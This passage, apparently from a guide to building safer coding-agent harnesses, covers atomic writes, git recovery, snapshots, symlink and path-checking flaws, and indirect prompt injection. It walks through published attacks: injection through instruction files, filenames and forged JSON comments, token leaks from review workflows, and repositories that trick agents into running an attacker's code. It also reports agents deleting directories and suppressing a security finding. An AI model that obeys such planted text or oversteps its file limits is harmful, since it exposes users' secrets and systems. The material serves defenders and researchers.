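The script compares the file's current hash with `$seen`, the hash from when the model read the file. If the user has saved a change since then, the hashes differ and the script stops. In the 10:03 example, the user would keep the bug fix and the agent would have to read the file again. The comparison also prevents the model from replacing an existing file it has never read, because the file has a hash and `$seen` is empty. For a new file, both are empty and the write goes ahead.

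The check leaves two small gaps. The user could save the file between the comparison and the rename. More commonly, the user has unsaved changes in an editor, which don't affect the hash. Most editors warn that the file has changed on disk, but a user who dismisses the warning may then overwrite the agent's work.

This check also works only if the harness reads the file. If the model can run commands, it may read a file with `cat`, and the harness can't easily tell which file it read or when. A small agent that allows commands should still have its own tool for reading files and require the model to use it before a write.

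`diff` lists the removed lines, which makes a placeholder comment or a missing half of a file easy to see. Here it only prints them, but an agent that waits for the user's approval should ask for it between the `diff` line and the hash comparison, so that the comparison also catches changes made while the user is reading.

Rejecting any file that shrinks by more than half would automate this step, but it would have missed the earlier example, where 341 of 600 lines (57%) remained. A lower threshold catches more but also blocks legitimate cleanups. Searching for common placeholder comments is easy and worth adding, although it will miss some because the model can phrase them in many ways.

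None of these lines affects what happens when the model runs a command. For that, the user needs another copy.

### What git can restore

Developers who use git can already recover committed work. If the agent ruins a tracked file, `git restore parser.py` brings back the last committed version, provided nobody has staged the ruined one. If the agent deletes the whole folder, a copy of the repository on another server survives. Many of the losses that Zhong and colleagues classed as easy to recover were probably losses of committed work.

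Git is much less help with everything else:

- **Uncommitted work.** Git can restore the last commit, but not the three hours of changes since. If the user had run `git add`, git may still have a copy of the file in its internal storage, though finding it takes some expertise.
- **Untracked files.** Git has never stored a copy of a new file that nobody has added.
- **Ignored files.** These include `.env` and often local databases and large data files, some of which took a long time to produce.
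- **Data outside the repository.** In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the agent in Antigravity, Google's coding program, deleted the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders without sending anything to the Recycle Bin. PocketOS's database wasn't in a repository either.

An agent can also use git to destroy work. OpenAI's system card warns that a request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to commands like `git clean -xfd` and `git reset --hard`. The first deletes untracked files, including ignored ones, and the second discards uncommitted changes to tracked files. Neither asks for confirmation. Zhong and colleagues note that git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can also delete or overwrite.

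Committing everything before each run closes the first two gaps with little effort, as long as the user checks that the commit contains no secrets. Pushing the commit to another server also protects it if the agent deletes `.git`. Neither step protects ignored files or anything outside the repository.

### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of a folder or disk as it was at one moment. The simplest version for a small project is an archive that the script makes before it sends the first request:

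```sh
mkdir -p "$HOME/agent-snapshots"
tar -czf "$HOME/agent-snapshots/$(date +%Y%m%d-%H%M%S).tar.gz" .
```

Unlike a commit, a full copy of the workspace includes untracked and ignored files and the `.git` folder. It also includes every password in the workspace, so the user should delete old archives. Copying a project of many gigabytes before each run is too slow, but some filesystems, including Btrfs and ZFS, can take snapshots almost instantly because they store only what changes later. Zhong and colleagues point out that restoring a whole filesystem can also discard unrelated work the user did after the snapshot.

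The archive belongs to the same account as the agent, so a command that deletes the home directory deletes the archive too. A backup is much safer on an external disk that the user disconnects, or with a service that keeps old versions and requires a separate login to delete them.

Zhong and colleagues built a more thorough system for Linux called YoloFS. It keeps all of an agent's changes in a separate store and applies them to the user's files only after the user accepts them. The agent can't accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded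 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS.

These results are encouraging, but the tests come from the system's own developers and cover only 11 tasks. The system still depends on the user reading the list of changes at the end of the session.

A snapshot of the user's disk can't restore a database on somebody else's server. Remote data has to be protected on the server, either by a delay like the one Railway added or by a backup that the agent's credentials can't delete.

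## Writes that land outside the workspace or run later

The safer write in the last section keeps a file's old contents until the new ones are ready, but it still goes to whatever path the model returned. A path is only a name, and the object the operating system opens may not be the file that name suggests. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) traces many of the published attacks on coding agents to cases where a check approves a name and a later step acts on a different object.

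A write to the intended file can also cause trouble. It may have no effect until another program reads or runs the file days later.

### Comparing paths as text

Suppose the workspace is `/home/ana/shop`, and the author of the example agent adds the obvious test:

```sh
case "$path" in
  /home/ana/shop*) ;;
  *) exit 1 ;;
esac
```

The script now continues only if the path begins with the name of the workspace. All of these paths pass:

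| Path in the model's reply | Where the file is |
|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop/parser.py` | In the workspace |
| `/home/ana/shop-backup/parser.py` | In another folder whose name starts the same way |
| `/home/ana/shop/../taxes/2025.csv` | In `/home/ana/taxes`, because `..` means the parent directory |
| `/home/ana/shop/docs/intro.md` | In `/home/ana/website/docs`, if `docs` is a link to that folder |

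The test also rejects plain `parser.py`, which is how a model would usually name the file.

Adding a slash after `shop` fixes the problem with the backup folder, but `..` is harder to handle. Rejecting every path that contains `..` is safer than cancelling it out as text, which would turn `docs/../notes.txt` into `notes.txt`. If `docs` is a link, the operating system follows it before going up one level, so the file is really `/home/ana/website/notes.txt`.

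A symbolic link is a small file that holds another path, which the operating system follows when it reaches the link. Comparing the text of paths cannot detect a link, because nothing in the path shows that `docs` is one. Git stores symbolic links, so they can arrive with a clone or a pull, and many projects use them for ordinary purposes such as sharing a folder.

In the example agent's first version, `>` follows a symbolic link and empties the file it points to. The safer version uses `mv`, which normally replaces the link and leaves that file alone. This protection is only partial, because a link earlier in the path still redirects the write, and if the last name in the path is a link to a folder, `mv` puts the new file inside that folder.

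A hard link is a second name for the same file. Both names refer to the file equally, so resolving one doesn't reveal the other. Git doesn't store hard links, but an archive or a local program can create them. If `notes.txt` and `.env` are two names for one file, a rule that protects `.env` won't stop an agent from reading the passwords through `notes.txt`. Writing to `notes.txt` with `>` changes the file under both names, while renaming a new file over `notes.txt` leaves `.env` unchanged. The operating system counts a file's names, so a harness can at least detect that there is more than one.

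A rule that looks only for `.env` also misses `.ENV`, which macOS treats as the same name by default. The harness can look up the stored spelling of an existing file's name, but a new file doesn't have one yet. An early version of Commey's system allowed a write to an editor's settings folder if the request spelled the folder's name in capitals.

Finally, the location a path leads to can change after the harness has checked it. If another process replaces a folder with a link between the check and the write, the harness writes somewhere it never approved. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a fault of this kind in Claude Code, fixed in version 2.1.251, in which the tools for reading and changing files could follow a link swapped after the permission check. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (rulestack, 2026) ties the fix to a macOS vulnerability. Claude Code's sandbox confines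 shell commands, but its file tools run outside it. A confined command could therefore change a link so that the file tool wrote outside the workspace, which the command couldn't do itself.

Harness authors keep missing cases like these. Claude Code users can block it from opening particular files, but OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes how it could still open a blocked file through a link. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes much the same fault four months later, and Claude Code version 2.1.251 fixed another in the search tools. Commey found eight flaws in a system designed to close the gap between names and objects, and seven were new examples of that gap.

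### GhostApproval

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, reports that six coding assistants could write through a link in a project to a file outside it. The files at risk included the list of SSH keys allowed to log in to the computer and the startup file the shell runs when the user opens a terminal. Three assistants asked for approval first but showed only the link's name, while the other three wrote to the disk before the user could refuse.

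| Assistant | Behavior in the tests | Position on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asked, showing the link's name | Anthropic had rejected the report, but newer versions warned about links |
| Cursor | Asked, showing the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Asked, showing the link's name | Fixed in May |
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote, then offered to undo | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
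| Windsurf | Wrote, then showed Accept and Reject buttons | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Augment | Read and wrote without asking | Acknowledged, no fix |

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), the security company Adversa AI had published the same pattern in May, under the name SymJack, after testing a partly different set of six agents.

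Anthropic argued that the result is outside its threat model if a user tells Claude Code that they trust a directory and then approves an edit that goes through a malicious link in that directory.

The argument about trust is partly right, because someone who opens a hostile project and runs its tests has already let it run code, with or without links. A better prompt can't make that safe. But users give their trust once, and the folder's contents can change with every pull. They are also asked about the folder, while the file at risk is outside it.

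Users may not know what they are agreeing to, either. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) notes that an earlier version of Claude Code's question didn't properly explain that accepting would let the tool execute files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic changed the wording.

The researcher Gal Weizman says in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that a coding tool is unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic and Microsoft had cited the trust question when they declined his company's reports of a different flaw. Weizman has an interest in the dispute, but his description of how people respond is plausible.

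The point about approval is much weaker, because a person who approves an edit to `settings.json` hasn't decided to change their shell's startup file. In one of Wiz's tests, Claude correctly identified the file as a shell configuration file in its reasoning, but the approval prompt gave only the link's name. A link can mislead the user in the same way even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's argument may be a reasonable way to decide which reports count as vulnerabilities, but it doesn't justify leaving the real destination out of the prompt.

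Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped a warning about links in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report, as part of its own security work. Wiz nevertheless lists version 2.1.42 as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files. Wiz doesn't explain the discrepancy in its post.

The same argument came up in November over Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, reports a researcher's claim that version 2.1.322 of the extension still showed only the link's path, although the command-line program showed the real path. By the researcher's account, Anthropic replied that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displayed were not part of the security control. The researcher asked why Claude Code requests approval for these writes at all if trusting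 the folder already covers the links in it. That is a good objection, since an approval protects the user very little if they can't tell what it is for. Until the extension changes, the researcher suggests running `realpath` on the displayed path to find the file's real location before approving the write.

### Files that other programs run

An agent can change what the computer runs even if it writes only inside the workspace. For example, some developers keep their shell's startup file in a git repository and link to it from their home directory. If the agent works in that repository, the file is inside the workspace and its path contains no links, but editing it still changes what happens each time the user opens a terminal.

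Many other files do nothing until another program reads them:

| File | Program that uses it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Build scripts, such as a `Makefile` | The build program | At the next build |
| Test files | The test runner | At the next test run |
| Editor tasks in `.vscode/` | The editor | When the user starts one, or when the folder opens if the settings allow it |
| Git hooks and `.git/config` | Git | At a later git command, sometimes one as ordinary as `git status` |
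| A Python virtual environment (a folder with its own copy of Python or a link to one) | The editor | When it looks for Python versions to use |
| Shell startup files, such as `~/.zshrc` | The shell | When the user next opens a terminal |
| Agent settings, such as those in `.claude/` | The coding agent | At the next session, or when an event triggers a hook |
| Workflows in `.github/` | GitHub's servers | Often after the next push |

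An agent that can only write files can therefore cause code to run. Suppose the user asks the example agent, with commands off, to tidy a `Makefile`. The model returns a version that still contains this rule:

```make
clean:
	rm -rf $(OUT)/*
```

The model has dropped the line that set `OUT` to the name of a build folder, perhaps because it looked redundant. Nothing happens when the agent saves the file, but on Friday the user runs `make clean`. The build program replaces the undefined `OUT` with an empty string, so the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and tries to delete everything on the disk that the user's account can delete. `ALLOW_COMMANDS` makes no difference, because the agent's script never runs the command.

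File permissions prevent a few of these problems. On Linux and macOS, Git runs a hook only if the file is marked as executable, and new files from the example agent aren't. But if the agent overwrites an existing executable hook, the file keeps its permission and the new contents will run. Build scripts, tests and settings files usually don't need this permission, because another program reads them.

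A sandbox around the agent's commands may not help either, because the user's editor and terminal run outside it. Commey cites seven sandbox escapes published by the company Pillar Security. Most left the sandbox intact and relied on a file in the workspace that a program outside the sandbox later ran.

The agent's own settings are especially sensitive. For example, a write to Claude Code's file of saved approvals can loosen the limits on the next session. 송 reports that Adversa AI, in its SymJack research, used a link to make an agent overwrite its own settings. The Hacker News reports that in a real attack, a worm called Miasma placed agent configuration files in a Microsoft Azure repository, and that the worm's code ran as soon as a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories.

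### Checking the file before the write

A harness can close most of these gaps if it takes the steps in the right order:

1. Resolve the path to a file, following links and `..` as the operating system would.
2. Decide whether the agent may write to that file, and ignore the name in the model's reply from then on.
3. Refuse the write, or ask the user separately, if other programs run the file or take settings from it.
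4. Show the user the resolved path together with the changes.
5. Write to the resolved path without following any link that has appeared there since.

In the example agent, these lines go between the point where the script takes `$path` from the reply and the point where it creates the temporary file:

```sh
root=$(pwd -P)
dir=$(realpath "$(dirname "$path")") || exit 1
target="$dir/$(basename "$path")"

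case "$dir/" in
  "$root"/*) ;;
  *) echo "Outside the workspace: $target" >&2; exit 1 ;;
esac
if [ -L "$target" ] || [ -d "$target" ]; then
  echo "A link or a folder: $target" >&2; exit 1
fi

case "$(printf '%s' "${target#"$root"}" | tr 'A-Z' 'a-z')" in
  */.git|*/.git/*|*/.vscode/*|*/.claude/*|*/.github/*|*/head|*/pyvenv.cfg)
    echo "Other programs use this file: $target" >&2; exit 1 ;;
esac
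echo "Writing to $target"
```

`realpath` resolves the folder, and the first `case` compares the result with the real location of the workspace, including the final slash. The script then refuses to write if the last part of the path is a link. Some projects depend on links, so a larger harness might resolve that link too and apply the same tests to its target. The second `case` converts the path to lower case before comparing it with a short list of protected names.

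The rest of the safer write must use `$target` wherever it used `$path`. The first two tests should also run before the script reads a file for the model. Otherwise the script can follow a link to a password file in the home directory and send its contents to the provider. The script must also use `$target` when it records the hash at that point, because `sha256sum` prints the file's name next to the hash, and the outputs would never match if the name were spelled differently.

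If the harness asks for approval, it should display `$target` and write to that same path after the user approves. An early version of Commey's system tied approvals to the request instead, so after a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, the agent could point the link at `.env` and reuse the approval. The harness should also reject names with control characters, because these can change what the terminal displays.

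A shell script can't do the last step perfectly, because another process could still replace one of the folders in `$target` with a link after the tests. Languages such as C, Python and Go give access to system calls that prevent this. The harness opens the workspace folder, then each folder below it in turn, refusing links at every step. It creates the temporary file in the last folder it opened and renames it there. Commey built a broker that writes this way (see the section on confinement). The shell version's remaining risk is small if commands are off and nobody else is changing the workspace.

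If the agent can run shell commands, it can avoid all of these tests by writing a file from the shell. Running `git status` afterwards can miss the damage because it doesn't show files outside the project or changes inside `.git`. The Hacker News suggests that after working in an unfamiliar repository, users check when the shell's startup file, the SSH keys and the agent's settings last changed.

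The list of protected names also needs upkeep. A rule for `.git` alone isn't enough, because git accepts a folder with any name as a repository if it contains the right files. So the script looks for `HEAD`, one of the files git requires, and for `pyvenv.cfg`, which marks a Python virtual environment. Both names come from Commey's rules, which cover only the tools Commey knew about, and the user will have others.

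Tests and build scripts can't go on the list, because changing them is a normal part of a coding agent's work and a harness that refused every such edit would be useless for many tasks. Someone has to read changes to those files before the next build.

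## Instructions hidden in repository content

A coding agent reads files, so the text in a file can change what the agent does even if nobody runs the file. Suppose the user asks the example agent to fix a failing test, and somebody has added a comment to the test file with a request for a copy of the project's settings. If the model treats the comment as part of its task, its next reply contains a command that the user never requested, and the script runs that command.

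Hiding instructions in repository content is indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts text where an agent is likely to read it and waits for a user to start a task, without typing anything into the agent.

Malicious code, jailbreaks and model errors can produce the same harmful command as an indirect injection, but they are different problems. Malicious code does damage when somebody runs it, whether or not they use an agent. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's rules, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, distinguish the two by what the attacker controls, which is the user's prompt in a jailbreak and only the data that tools fetch in an indirect injection. When GPT-5.6 deleted home directories, the error was the model's own, so checking the repository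 for hostile text would not have helped.

### Three premises and their weak points

The case that coding agents in general have this weakness rests on three premises:

1. The model receives instructions and data in one stream of text.
2. People other than the user can write part of that data.
3. The harness acts on the model's output with the user's authority.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that the developer's request, the workspace files and live data from other services all reach the model as a single stream of tokens, with no structural boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read.

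Providers' interfaces label system instructions, user messages and tool results separately, and providers train models to give less weight to commands in tool results. This works better than many warnings suggest. When Choi and colleagues tried 935 injected instructions on an agent that used GPT-5.2 and no extra defenses, only about two (0.2%) succeeded. But a model's response to a label is learned, and no code enforces it. A small agent may also discard the labels. The simplest way to build the example agent's `$body` is to paste the listing, the request and any command output into one user message, so the model has to infer from the text who wrote what. The provider's own format for tool calls and results keeps the labels, which is a good reason to use it.

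The second premise can apply even to someone who works alone on private code. Nobody else can edit that person's files, but the agent also reads error messages from installed packages, documentation from the web, and rule files or "skills" (packaged instructions for a type of task) that the user has downloaded. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 published skills.

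The instructions may even come from someone the user has good reason to trust. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, added concealed instructions meant to make coding agents delete tests and code. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, reports that Claude Code detected the instructions and stopped, but other agents did not.

Users have the most control over the third premise because they can turn commands off, require approval or confine the agent, as the next two sections explain. But none of these measures makes the agent's output trustworthy. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed without terminal access if the assistant wrote the harmful operation into source code that the developer would later run. If the agent's job is to review code, the harmful output may be a single sentence approving a bad change.

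The premises therefore hold for most coding agents. They show that somebody else's text can lead to an action the user didn't want, but not how often it will.

### Where the text gets in

The table lists the main entry points, starting with the text that a model has most reason to obey.

| Source of the text | How it reaches the model | Why the model might follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` | Many harnesses load them at the start of each session | The harness presents them as guidance from the project's owner |
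| README files and setup guides | The model opens them to find out how to build the project | Their purpose is to tell the reader what to do |
| Command output and error messages | The harness returns them after each command | The model is trying to fix the error |
| Issues and descriptions of proposed changes | The user or a tool adds them to the task | They often describe the task itself |
| Code comments | The model opens the file that contains them | They explain code, and occasionally say how to handle it |
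| File names | The harness sends them in the workspace listing | They are only labels, but may be in the same message as the request |

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) measured a large gap between instruction files and the text of issues and proposed changes. The rest of the order is a rough judgment and depends on how the harness presents each kind of text.

File names can contain instructions, which are easy to overlook because people rarely expect them in a directory listing. The names reach the model before it opens any file, so restricting which files the agent may read doesn't block them. Tenable's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025) reports that Windsurf added a file's name to the prompt and that the model could follow instructions in it. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes the same fault in GitHub's assistant, although the attack didn't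 work every time.

Most Linux filesystems allow 255 bytes in a file name, which is enough for a sentence or two. A name can also contain a line break. When the example agent pipes the output of `find` into its listing, that one file appears as two entries, and the second can be the name of a file that doesn't exist. A stricter listing avoids both problems in most cases:

```sh
listing=$(git ls-files |
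  LC_ALL=C grep -E '^[A-Za-z0-9._/-]{1,120}$' | head -n 500)
```

This filter keeps only paths of up to 120 characters made of letters, digits and four common symbols. Git puts quotation marks around any name that contains a line break, so the filter drops those names. It also drops names with spaces, which removes ordinary sentences, but an attacker could still join words with hyphens. The listing will omit some harmless files too, including any with accented letters in their names, and the user has to mention those in the request.

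### What a thief needs

An injection can steal data only if the agent reads content that an attacker could have written, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside world. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker needs the first to get instructions to the model, the second to have something worth stealing, and the third to receive it.

The example agent meets all three conditions only when commands are on. With commands off, it doesn't meet the third, because it contacts only the model's provider, where the attacker can't collect anything.

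In principle, removing any one condition prevents the theft, but the third condition is harder to remove than it looks. An automated agent that posts comments on a public project can leak data without connecting to the attacker's server, because the attacker can read the comments. Even if the agent can't run commands, it can write a file that opens a connection later, when the user runs it.

Willison's trifecta tests whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. Isbarov and colleagues go too far when they call it the precondition for prompt injection attacks in general. The jqwik instructions aimed to destroy files, which requires neither access to private data nor a way to send it out. An agent without all three parts of the trifecta can still delete a folder or approve a bad change.

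### Instruction files from strangers

Many GitHub projects have an agent review each pull request, a proposed set of changes. GitHub runs the agent on its own servers in an automated workflow. These agents meet Willison's three conditions by design, because they hold a token for the repository, read what strangers submit and post their replies in public. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to just one such agent, Anthropic's.

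Earlier tests of prompt injection mostly used simulated tools. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a program that creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits a pull request containing the attack, and checks what happened. They ran 11 attacks on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and the open-source agent Cline, with five runs of each. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

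Whether an attack worked depended heavily on where its text appeared. Of the nine models tested, six resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven followed both attacks in an instruction file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in this comparison. A request for Google's API key failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but worked in all five runs when it was in a `GEMINI.md` file.

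The cause is in the harness. Before reviewing a pull request, the workflow copies the project to the server with the proposed changes applied. If the changes include a new instruction file, the harness loads it and presents it to the model as guidance from the project's owner. The model then has no reliable way to tell that the pull request's author wrote it.

In one attack, the agent revealed the token that gives the workflow access to the repository. The standard step that copies the project saves this token, lightly encoded, in git's configuration so that later git commands can log in. If the agent prints the configuration in its review, it publishes the token. Three simpler attempts had failed because of the sandbox and network limits. A simulated test would probably have missed the successful attack, because a simulated repository has no saved token. When the researchers ran three established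 simulators on 14 attack routes that had worked on GitHub, one predicted four of them and the other two predicted none.

Setting `persist-credentials: false` in the workflow stops git from keeping the token. In a test of nine attacks, this setting stopped three and didn't interfere with any of the five ordinary reviews. It's worth adding whether or not a project uses an agent.

No such setting prevents attacks on the agent's judgment. The researchers submitted a security module with a deliberate flaw and, in an accompanying instruction file, told reviewers to leave that type of problem to another team. Claude had found the flaw in a run without the file, but didn't report it when the file was present. The agent hadn't run a command or opened a credential, so a permission rule had nothing to block.

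Combining the git setting with tighter tool limits and removing Markdown files from the copied project reduced the number of successful attacks from nine to two, but the agent could no longer handle one of the five ordinary reviews. Refusing to review pull requests from people outside a trusted list stopped the last two attacks, but the agent then handled only three of the five ordinary reviews. Each attack was run only five times, so one that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

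The same fault affects a user on a laptop who downloads a contributor's branch and starts an agent in it. The example agent doesn't load instruction files. An author who adds the feature can take the file from the main branch, whatever branch the user is working on:

```sh
rules=$(git show main:AGENTS.md)
```

A stranger's proposed file then has no effect until somebody merges it into the main branch. The command doesn't help if that person merges a harmful file without reading it, or if an attacker owns the repository.

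Researchers at the security company Novee reached similar conclusions by attacking the workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own repositories. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Novee's Elad Meged says that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism" and that the real faults were in how each harness decided what to trust. Anthropic's workflow approved a command because the command only read data, then published the output by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they leaked secrets. When Google's workflow ran a command, it didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. In OpenAI's workflow, one stage could leave a file that the next stage trusted.

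Anthropic fixed each problem Meged reported, and he then found another. In the last round, he recovered secrets without connecting to an outside server. Novee sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in the subject, but Anthropic paid for his reports and Google gave its fault the highest possible severity score. All three companies have far more people to work on a harness than the author of a 40-line script does.

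### Instructions to write worse code

An attacker can also use an instruction file to try something less obvious than stealing a token. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested whether a file could make agents write insecure code that still passed its tests.

The experiment used 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, a set of programming problems from real C and C++ projects, each with tests for function and security. For each of 12 types of weakness, there were two instruction files that presented safety checks as bad engineering. One recommended leaving the checks out, and the other required it. Claude Code completed the tasks with Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode completed them with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

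The files had no clear effect on security. Compared with runs without a file, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. In 30 of the 204 pairs of solutions, only one solution was secure, and it was the one written with the file in 15 of those pairs.

This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because each agent attempted each task only once per condition. The largest change was three tasks. Even if a file had no effect, five tasks whose results differed between conditions would all change in the same direction by chance one time in 16, and six would do so one time in 32. The experiment could therefore detect only a large effect. The researchers plan to repeat each task at least three times.

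The result doesn't contradict GitInject either. A request to print a token succeeds or fails outright, while a general preference for fewer checks competes with what the model has learned about writing C. The two studies also used different models, and Sonnet 5.5 is newer than any Claude model in GitInject.

Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the user, and in one case warned that it had left out a check because of an instruction in the file. OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which many users never read. In 18 sessions, the reasoning described the file as an attack, but the final message mentioned the file in only four of them.

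Recognizing the attack didn't guarantee safe code. In one session, DeepSeek described the file in its reasoning as "an adversarial instruction trying to make me write unsafe code" and decided to ignore it. Its solution was still insecure, while the one it wrote without the file was secure. With only one attempt in each condition, the file may not have caused the difference. Whether or not an agent flags a malicious instruction, users can't assume its code is secure.

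### Forged authors

A careful user might tell the agent to follow advice only from a project's maintainers. Choi and colleagues showed how an attacker can get around this restriction without giving the model any new instruction, using a method they call agent data injection.

Suppose the user asks an agent to apply the fix that a maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. The agent fetches the comments as JSON, which stores each author's name and role next to the comment's text. GitHub fills in the name and role, so they are trustworthy, but the commenter can put anything in the text. An attacker writes a comment that includes an imitation of the start of another comment, complete with a maintainer's name. An ordinary program would still read this as one comment by the attacker, but the model may read it as two and follow the instructions in the fake one.

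The researchers express the difference in a formula. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. A successful instruction injection makes the model behave as if *A* were part of *I*:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

A successful data injection makes it behave as if *A* were part of *T*:

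LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

In the second case, the model still does the user's task, but with false information, so a defense that looks for foreign commands finds none.

Escaping is the usual protection against forged data, but language models don't apply its rules as strictly as ordinary programs do. In JSON, escaping puts a backslash before any quotation mark that belongs to the text, so a program never mistakes it for the end of the text. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forged JSON entries succeeded in 31% to 43% of tests, even though they were escaped. Some worked even with the wrong symbols, such as dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

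The same GPT-5.2 agent that followed only 0.2% of injected instructions accepted forged data in 49.1% of 108 attacks. These tests used simulated email, banking and similar services, but the researchers also made the attack work on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, where a forged maintainer's comment led the agent to run an attacker's command. All three asked for approval first, but they also told the user that the maintainer had recommended the command, which would encourage most users to accept.

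Adding a random string that the attacker can't guess to each field's name reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7% with little loss of usefulness. One design that tracks the source of every piece of data stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 86.5% without it.

For a small agent with a known task, it is simpler to let ordinary code check the author. These lines fetch the comments on issue 42 and keep only those by the repository's owner or members of the organization that owns it:

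```sh
gh issue view 42 --json comments | jq -r '.comments[] |
  select(.authorAssociation == "OWNER" or
         .authorAssociation == "MEMBER") | .body'
```

`jq` follows JSON's rules exactly, so it treats a forged comment as part of the attacker's text and drops both. The harness has to run these lines itself and give the model only the result. Projects with outside maintainers need a longer list of accepted roles. The filter can't detect a stolen maintainer account.

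### Attacks without a suspicious sentence

Some attacks contain no text that a filter could reasonably flag. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security team that used a repository with normal setup instructions and no malicious code. The repository's software was built to fail on first use with a message telling the user to run a setup command. The agent ran it, as it would for any similar error, and the command fetched the attacker's program from elsewhere. This gave the attacker control of the computer with the developer's permissions.

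It's debatable whether this is prompt injection, because a person who followed the same instructions would have had the same result. But a developer might stop at an unfamiliar command, while an agent in a loop tends to try any fix given in the error message. Either way, the remedy is to treat the setup steps of an unfamiliar project as untrusted code.

The AI Now Institute built a version of this attack that targets users who ask an agent to check a library's security. Its researchers added a harmful program to a copy of a Python library and changed the README to recommend a security check that would run the program. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents were in modes where a second model approves most actions in place of the user. Both inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found no prompt injection in the library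 when asked directly whether it contained any. The institute doesn't say how often the attack failed, so the result doesn't show how likely it is to succeed.

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often attacks succeed against agents working in repositories with malicious code. In its benchmark, CIPR, a script hidden in a build or test file sends a planted secret to a test server if the agent runs it. The researchers kept the attack the same and varied the user's request. They combined 20 repositories with four tasks, four styles of request, three sets of rules for the agent and two ways of hiding the script, for 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4.

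| Task | Runs in which the secret leaked |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

When the agent had read the poisoned file, it was also less likely to warn the user in test tasks (11.3%) than in installation tasks (35.7%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent inspects a build file before using it, but treats a test file as something to run. OpenCode, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, were also most vulnerable when running tests, although Claude Code leaked less often overall.

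The wording of the request mattered less. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a leak by 29% compared with clear ones. The paper gives two conflicting explanations: either the agent explored more and found the bad file, or it did less and never reached it. In the one example the researchers describe in detail, the agent did less, running two test commands instead of six. The lower odds aren't a good reason to write vague requests. Requests full of typos seemed to lead to slightly more leaks, but the difference could be due to chance.

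Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn users more often without clearly reducing the leaks. Many warnings came after the script had already run. A small agent that runs tests in a stranger's project therefore needs protection in place before it runs the first command.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

Models have become much better at resisting hidden instructions. When Liu and colleagues tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with poisoned rule files in 2025, 41% to 84% of attacks succeeded, depending on the setup. By February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat. The same model did much worse when it operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or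 57.1% with extra safeguards.

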